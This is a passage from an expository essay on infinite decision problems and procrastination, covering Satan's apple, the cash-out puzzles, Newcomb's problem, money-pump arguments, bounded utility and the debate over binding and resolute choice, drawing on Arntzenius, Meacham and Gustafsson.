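To ease the burden on early generations, Shiell adds a parameter for aversion to inequality. A higher value raises early consumption and delays arrival at the golden rule. In the limit, only the worst-off generation counts, and the economy never grows. With the output function used above, an economy that starts with capital of 100 per head would consume 8 per head forever, although saving could eventually have brought consumption close to 12.5.

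Shiell also considers Graciela Chichilnisky's 1996 proposal, which combines discounted welfare with its long-run average so that neither the present nor the future alone determines the choice. He objects that it doesn't treat people or generations equally. Such a mixture can also cause procrastination, as in the two-state switching problem of Flesch and colleagues, where it made the agent want to switch eventually but always one period later.

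The ban on falling consumption depends on the golden rule, which gives the planner a highest level to aim for, and the 5 per cent fund has no such level. An agent could save for a while and then spend a constant amount for ever, living off the growth. Waiting one more period would raise its welfare by about 2.5 per cent in every later period, which would make up for the lost period after about 41 periods. Consumption never falls on any of these paths, yet each is worse than the one on which spending starts a period later. The ban is disastrous for the cake because the only policy it allows is to eat nothing. An agent that ate any slice would have to eat at least as much in every later period, and a finite cake would run out.

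## What should an agent do when no policy is optimal?

An undiscounted agent in the bounded cash-out has no optimal policy, but it must still choose a policy. The obvious advice is to settle for one that is near-optimal. Acting in period n yields 1/(n+1) less than the supremum, so the agent loses at most ε if it acts in any period with n + 1 ≥ 1/ε.

It doesn't have to pick a date. It can instead act with the same small probability p in every period, for an expected payment of

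1 − p × (ln(1/p) − 1 + p)/(1 − p)²

| Probability of acting in each period | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average period in which the agent acts | 2 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | never |
| Expected payment | 0.614 | 0.827 | 0.963 | 0.994 | 0 |

Lowering the probability of acting in each period raises the expected payment towards 1, but at probability zero the agent never acts and gets 0. The agent now has to choose a probability instead of a date, and neither choice has a best answer. Randomising also risks acting early. With p = 0.01 the agent acts in period 100 on average, but it has almost a 10 per cent chance of acting in the first ten periods, so its expected payment is only about what it would get by acting in period 26.

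In the unbounded cash-out that pays n on date n, no date is near-optimal, because the supremum is infinite and every payment is finite. Defining "near-optimal" by a proportional margin doesn't help, because waiting a thousand times as long would always pay a thousand times as much.

Under the rule Meacham (2010) adopts in *Binding and Its Consequences*, an agent may choose any option within some tiny distance of the least upper bound on the available expected utilities. If there is no upper bound, the agent may choose any option above some huge threshold. The exact numbers are arbitrary, but they matter much more when there is no upper bound. Tightening the margin from a thousandth to a millionth changes the bounded payment by less than a thousandth, while raising the threshold from a thousand to a million makes the unbounded payment a thousand times larger.

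Arntzenius and colleagues make the same distinction with a story in which God lets a person choose any finite lifespan. If the value of a longer life rises towards a ceiling, "pick a large number" is vague but useful advice. If the value is proportional to the length, even that advice requires an arbitrary threshold. They conclude that there is no single answer to what the person should choose. One can only rank the choices, with two years better than one and three better than two.

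A ranking doesn't explain what would make someone ask for one number rather than another. Arntzenius and colleagues compare this to Buridan's ass, which stands between two equally attractive bales of hay and will eat one rather than starve. The comparison is imperfect because the ass can't choose badly between equally good bales, whereas every lifespan is worse than some other.

### A day in Hell for two in Heaven

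The story of the man in Purgatory, who can earn two days in Heaven with each day in Hell, is a puzzle that Arntzenius and colleagues call "Trumped". Here waiting hurts, so discounting has more to work on than in the cash-outs. Let a day in Heaven be worth 1, a day in Hell −1 and a day in Purgatory 0. With a discount factor of β, leaving after n days in Hell is worth

(2β^n − β^(3n) − 1)/(1 − β)

| Days in Hell before leaving | 1 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 100 | never leaves |
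|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total without discounting | 1 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 100 | minus infinity |
| Value with β = 0.99 | 0.97 | 6.9 | 8.9 | 3.9 | −31.7 | −100 |

The discounted value is highest when β^(2n) is about 2/3, which means staying in Hell for 20 days if β = 0.99 and about 2,027 days if β = 0.9999. Each extra day in Hell postpones all the Heaven the man has already earned, so the loss from waiting another day grows as he earns more. If β = 0.99 and he stays for 48 days or more, he would have done better to refuse the first deal.

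Without discounting, every departure date is worse than the next. Arntzenius and colleagues look for the mistake in how the man evaluates each deal. Every evening he weighs one day in Hell against two in Heaven, as if he were sure to receive the days in Heaven. But he receives them only if he eventually refuses a deal, so he has to consider which later deals he will accept. They add that the story omits facts he would need, such as whether God will make new offers after a refusal.

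Barrett and Arntzenius (1999), in *An Infinite Decision Puzzle*, show how badly an agent can do by judging each transaction on its own. A stack holds infinitely many numbered dollar bills. At the nth offer, the agent can either take one bill, or take 2^(n+1) bills and permanently give up the lowest-numbered bill it holds. Taking one bill always makes a profit of $1, while the other option makes $3 on the first offer, $7 on the second, and more each time after that. But an agent that always chooses the larger profit gives up bills 1, 2, 3 and so on, and has nothing after infinitely many offers, whereas an agent that always takes one bill keeps every bill it took.

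### Satan's apple

An agent can foresee all its later choices and still do badly. In "Satan's apple", another puzzle from Arntzenius and colleagues, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many numbered pieces and lets Eve take whichever she likes. She gets to eat every piece she takes, but she loses her place in the Garden of Eden if and only if she takes infinitely many. She cares most about staying in the Garden, and after that about eating as much apple as possible.

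In Meacham's numerical version, the pieces are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on of the apple, each piece is worth its size to Eve, and expulsion is worth −10.

| Pieces Eve takes | none | first | first 7 | first 20 | all but the first | all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility | 0 | 0.5 | 0.992 | 0.999999 | −9.5 | −9 |

Satan advises Eve to consider one piece at a time. The first piece adds 1/2 whatever else she takes, because a single piece can't turn a finite collection into an infinite one and so can't affect whether she has to leave the Garden. The same argument applies to every other piece, so she takes them all and ends up with −9.

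Suppose first that Eve must choose her whole collection at once. Arntzenius and colleagues agree that each piece is worth adding to any collection, but deny that Eve must therefore take every piece. They compare her choice to dressing for a party. If green trousers look better than any others with every combination of shirt and shoes, a person with finitely many outfits should wear the green trousers. At least one outfit is best, and it must include the green trousers, since changing into them would improve any outfit without them. Eve has no best collection, so this proof doesn't apply to her. She should take some large finite number of pieces, and the first seven bring her within 0.01 of the supremum.

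In the sequential version, Satan offers the pieces one after another, each in half the time of the one before, so he finishes within two minutes. If Eve can bind herself irrevocably at the start, for example to taking the first million pieces and no others, she faces the same choice as before. If she can't, she has to consider how taking one piece will affect her later choices. Suppose she believes that taking the first piece would lead her to take all the others, and refusing it would lead her to refuse them all. Then she should refuse it, because 0 is better than −9.

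This influence has to be extremely reliable. The philosopher Jamie Dreier pointed out that if Eve had even a one-in-ten-million chance of taking each later piece, independently of the others, she would be certain to take infinitely many, when she can safely take only finitely many. In the bounded cash-out, the same unreliability would help the agent, who needs to lapse only once. If it meant to wait forever but had a one-in-ten-million chance of acting by mistake in each period, it would be certain to act eventually, with an expected payment of about 0.9999985.

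The hardest case is an Eve who is certain that her present choice will not influence her later ones. She should take each piece, since taking it is better whatever she does afterwards. Planning to stop after a million pieces doesn't help, because she will have the same reason to take the next one. Arntzenius and colleagues accept that rationality requires this Eve to take every piece and lose the Garden.

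### Ruin without irrationality

To make this result easier to accept, they replace Eve with an infinite group of advisors in separate cubicles, each deciding about one piece. All of them want only what is best for her. Advisor 37 can't affect what the others do, so he should recommend taking piece 37, and every other advisor should reason the same way about his own piece. Eve loses the Garden although no advisor has made a mistake. The paper argues that Eve at one moment can be as powerless over Eve at the next as one advisor is over another.

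An evidential decision theorist, who judges a choice by what it indicates as well as what it causes, might disagree. If the advisors think alike, a refusal by advisor 37 is evidence that the others will refuse too. Arntzenius and colleagues reject this reasoning because they are causal decision theorists, who count only what a choice causes.

They also reject a separate standard of rationality for whole sequences of choices. They argue that such a standard "would have no motivational force" because people only ever face particular decisions at particular times. If each decision is rational, there is nothing left to criticise. The ability to bind oneself is valuable, but lacking it is a misfortune rather than a fault of reasoning. Ulysses had himself tied to the mast because he expected the Sirens to distort his wishes, whereas Eve needs to bind herself even though her wishes never change.

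Their case of Fred raises a difficulty for this view. Fred has to say "0" or "1" on each of infinitely many occasions, and he wins a large prize if he says "1" infinitely often. No single answer affects whether he wins, so he is indifferent each time, and he always says "0". Arntzenius and colleagues reply that Fred may have been able to form an intention at the start to say "1" every time. If doing so would have made him more likely to win, he was irrational not to form it. If he had no such ability, he made no irrational decision. This reply works for Fred because he never has a reason to abandon his intention, but Eve has a reason to abandon hers as soon as Satan offers her a piece beyond her planned limit.

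### Is being unable to bind oneself an excuse?

Meacham calls the idea behind this defence the Binding Principle. Under this principle, a counterintuitive result doesn't count against a decision theory if it arises only for agents who can't bind themselves. He argues that anyone who accepts the principle has to accept its consequences elsewhere, and one of them is awkward for causal decision theorists.

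In Newcomb's problem, a very reliable predictor has put a million dollars in a closed box if she expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing if she expected the agent to take a second box as well. The second box always contains a thousand dollars. Evidential decision theorists take only the closed box and usually get a million. Causal decision theorists take both, since their choice can't change the contents, and usually get a thousand. Evidential theorists argue that these smaller winnings count against causal decision theory.

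Causal theorists can answer with cases in which evidential theorists do worse, such as one Arntzenius published in 2008. The Yankees have a 90 per cent chance of winning each of ten baseball games against the Red Sox. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, while a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the bettor whether she will win it. An evidential bettor chooses the Red Sox whichever prediction she hears, because a winning bet on them pays more and a losing bet on them loses less. She expects to lose $7 over the ten games, while a causal bettor bets on the Yankees every time and expects to gain $7.

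But an evidential bettor who could bind herself beforehand would bind herself to betting on the Yankees, so by the Binding Principle her losses don't count against evidential decision theory. Newcomb's problem still counts against causal decision theory, because the predictor may have filled the boxes before the agent was born, in which case no binding could causally affect what's in them. So anyone who uses the principle to excuse causal decision theory in Satan's apple gives up one of its best defences in Newcomb's problem, which is to point to the evidential bettor's losses.

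Meacham's main objection is that a problem in which Eve can bind herself is a different problem, so a theory's good results there don't excuse its ruinous advice in this one. Knowing everything would also help Eve, yet nobody would ignore a theory's bad results for agents who don't know everything. The excuse would be fair if every theory's advice led to ruin for an Eve who can't bind herself, but some theories avoid this. Meacham describes one, which he calls cohesive decision theory. It evaluates complete strategies using the beliefs and values the agent had at the start, and recommends doing now whatever the best strategy prescribes for her present situation. Eve can follow this advice without any power over her later choices.

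In Satan's apple, though, no strategy is best, so the theory can only permit a range of good ones. If it permits every strategy of taking the first N pieces, with N at least seven, then taking the next piece always fits some permitted strategy, so Eve could take every piece and the theory would permit each choice. Meacham notes that his theory allows her to stop but doesn't require her to. Hutter found the same problem with average reward, where working another day always fits some optimal schedule. The philosophers Michael Bratman, David Gauthier and Edward McClennen have proposed theories that avoid this problem by requiring an agent who has planned to stop at a certain piece to stop there.

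Judging whole strategies can also lead to bad advice for an agent who won't carry them out. Meacham's example is an alcoholic who likes the atmosphere of her local bar but expects to start drinking if she goes. The best strategy is to go and not drink, so cohesive decision theory recommends going.

### What happens to money-pump arguments?

A money pump is a series of trades that each appeal to a person but together leave her with less than she had at the start. Suppose someone prefers apple pie to blueberry, blueberry to cherry, and cherry to apple. She will pay a few cents for each exchange and end up with the pie she began with and less money. Philosophers use such examples to argue that her preferences are irrational.

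Eve's preferences look faultless by comparison, since she wants more apple but wants the Garden more. Yet Bartha, Barker and Hájek point out that an exploiter can money-pump agents like her too, because of the discontinuity at infinity. Each further piece improves her collection, but the infinite collection she approaches is far worse than any finite one. They consider whether such agents could be saved by binding or by deliberative dynamics, in which an agent's inclinations shift as she thinks a decision through. They conclude that if these solutions fail, money-pump arguments are invalid, because a person with perfectly good preferences can fall victim to a pump.

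Arntzenius and colleagues argue that someone who finds each of infinitely many bets favourable isn't committed to finding the whole package favourable, so a sure loss on the package doesn't show that she is irrational. This reply covers only infinite cases, so it doesn't defend the owner of the pies, who loses money after three exchanges.

Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, argues that the infinite pump fails against an agent who looks ahead. In his version, an exploiter makes a person an endless series of offers, each improving on what she holds. If she turns one down, she keeps what she has and the offers end. If she accepts them all, she has to return everything she gained and pay a little extra. Suppose rationality required her to accept every offer. At the first offer, she could then predict that she would accept all the later ones and end up with a loss, so she should refuse.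 Rationality therefore can't require her to accept them all. Using a more cautious rule for comparing options, Gustafsson shows that rationality can't permit her to accept them all either.

Gustafsson presents the argument as a reply to Arntzenius and colleagues, but refusing has a different effect in his case than in theirs. His trader ends the series by refusing once, whereas Eve still receives every later offer after refusing the first piece. If she is going to take the rest anyway, she loses 1/2 by refusing and gains nothing. The agent in the bounded cash-out is like the trader, because acting ends the problem. The argument therefore rules out endless waiting there, but it doesn't determine a date for acting, because the agent would also want to depart from any other rule for when to act.

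Gustafsson tentatively suggests that the trader should make no trades and keep what she started with. Any larger number of trades would be arbitrary, and someone who had planned to make a googolplex of them would have no reason to care about that number once she reached it. In the bounded cash-out, this would apparently mean taking 1/2 in period 1. That gives up a lot to avoid an arbitrary choice, since an agent that picked period 99 for no reason and kept to it would get 0.99.

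He also considers letting the trader refuse each offer with the smallest non-zero probability that comes to mind, which guarantees that she eventually stops. But when the dice come up for stopping, she may want to roll again. An agent in the bounded cash-out would feel the same temptation. Suppose it acts with probability 0.01 in each period and the dice come up for acting in period 100. Acting then pays about 0.990, while ignoring the dice once and resuming the policy from period 101 has an expected payment of about 0.994.

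According to Gustafsson, money-pump arguments can still work in these cases if only exploitation counts as a sign of irrationality. Whatever the trader does, she passes up some sure benefit, so passing one up can't show that she is irrational. But she can avoid paying for something she could have kept for free, so exploitation can still be a sign of irrationality.

### Would a ceiling on utility help?

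Many philosophers and economists respond to infinite puzzles by requiring that utilities have an upper bound, which helps with some of them. In one such puzzle, which Arntzenius and colleagues take from Vann McGee, a man called Ivan offers a series of bets on when a fair coin first lands tails.

| Bet | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loses | $1 if never tails | $4 if on toss 1 | $10 if on toss 2 | $22 if on toss 3 |
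| Wins | $3 if on toss 1 | $9 if on toss 2 | $21 if on toss 3 | $45 if on toss 4 |
| Expected gain | $1.50 | $0.25 | $0.125 | $0.0625 |

Every bet is favourable, and the first N have a total expected gain of 2 − 1/2^N dollars. But someone who accepts them all loses exactly $1 however the coin lands, because the prize from each bet is one dollar less than the loss on the next. So this is also a procrastination problem, with a supremum of 2 and a limit of −1. A ceiling on utility can prevent the problem. If losses count in full but no gain can be worth more than $1,000 to the bettor, the ninth bet is no longer favourable.

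A ceiling on utility does not help with Satan's apple or the bounded cash-out, whose utilities are already bounded. It turns the unbounded cash-out into the bounded one. If a payment of x is worth x/(x+1), acting in period n is worth n/(n+1), so the agent now has a near-optimal date but still no optimal one.

In the variant that pays 2^n, a ceiling even removes an optimal policy. Without a ceiling, tossing a coin each period and acting on the first head is optimal, because the expected payment is infinite. With the ceiling, the expected value of the coin-toss policy is 1/3 + 1/5 + 1/9 + ..., or about 0.76. This is less than the 0.8 from acting in period 2, and acting later is worth even more.

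The agent would have an optimal date if its utility reached a maximum instead of only approaching one. For example, if no payment above 0.99 were any better than 0.99, acting in period 99 would be optimal. But then waiting would no longer always improve the outcome, so this would not be a procrastination problem.

Arntzenius and colleagues also doubt that rationality requires a ceiling on utility. They imagine a Methuselah who would give up a certain dollar for any nonzero chance of living longer, provided the number of extra years was large enough. His preferences seem coherent, but only an unbounded utility function can represent them. A ceiling on each person's utility wouldn't stop Ivan either. He could divide his bets into small ones, each risking $1 for a prize of more than $2, and offer each bet to a different person. Each person would have a favourable bet, but the group would still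 be certain to lose.

### Single choices or whole plans?

Suppose an agent in the bounded cash-out planned to act in period 99 but, when that period arrives, prefers to act in period 100. Resolute choice means keeping to a plan that one would otherwise abandon, and Gustafsson argues against every version he finds in the literature. An agent that acts against its present preference seems irrational. If it changes its preference to fit the plan, it concedes that something was wrong with the old preference. If adopting the plan removes its ability to deviate, it has bound itself, which the problem doesn't allow. And if it values keeping to the plan for its own sake, it treats the mere fact that it made a decision as a reason to follow it.

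The first of these objections is weaker when no option is best. Gustafsson allows in a note that choosing against one's preference may be irrational only when there are finitely many options. If an agent had to choose its date permanently, it would prefer some other date whatever it chose, so this preference alone can't make its choice irrational. A defender of the plan can make the same argument in period 99. Someone who judges each choice separately will answer that the agent then has only two options, to act or to wait, and that waiting is better if it will act in the next period.

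Part of the dispute depends on whether making a plan changes what the agent will do. If it does, an agent that judges single choices also has a reason to make the plan, because planning is a choice with good consequences. If it doesn't, recommending the plan is like sending the alcoholic to the bar. Once that is settled, the two approaches disagree only about whether an agent that could keep to its plan should do so when the moment comes.

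Arntzenius and colleagues also describe a game with just two decisions that isolates that disagreement. A chance process sets the values of two lottery tickets so that, whatever one is worth, the other is worth more on average. A player learns that ticket A is worth $4. Ticket B is then worth $8 with probability 3/7 and $2 with probability 4/7, about $4.57 on average, so she pays a cent to exchange A for B. She then forgets what A was worth, learns that B is worth $8, and can pay another cent to reverse the exchange. A's expected value is now about $9.14, so she pays again. She ends up with A, two cents poorer than if she had refused both times.

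If she planned to refuse, she should break her plan at the first offer if we judge each choice separately, but keep to it if we judge whole plans. Arntzenius and colleagues see no mistake in either payment, and they accept Eve's ruin for the same reason. Someone who thinks the player should have kept to her plan must explain why an earlier decision should outweigh the better expected payment in front of her. The same explanation would give the agent in period 99 a reason to act. Without such an explanation, the agent needs a way to bind itself, just as the founder of a charitable trust can write a spending date into the deed.
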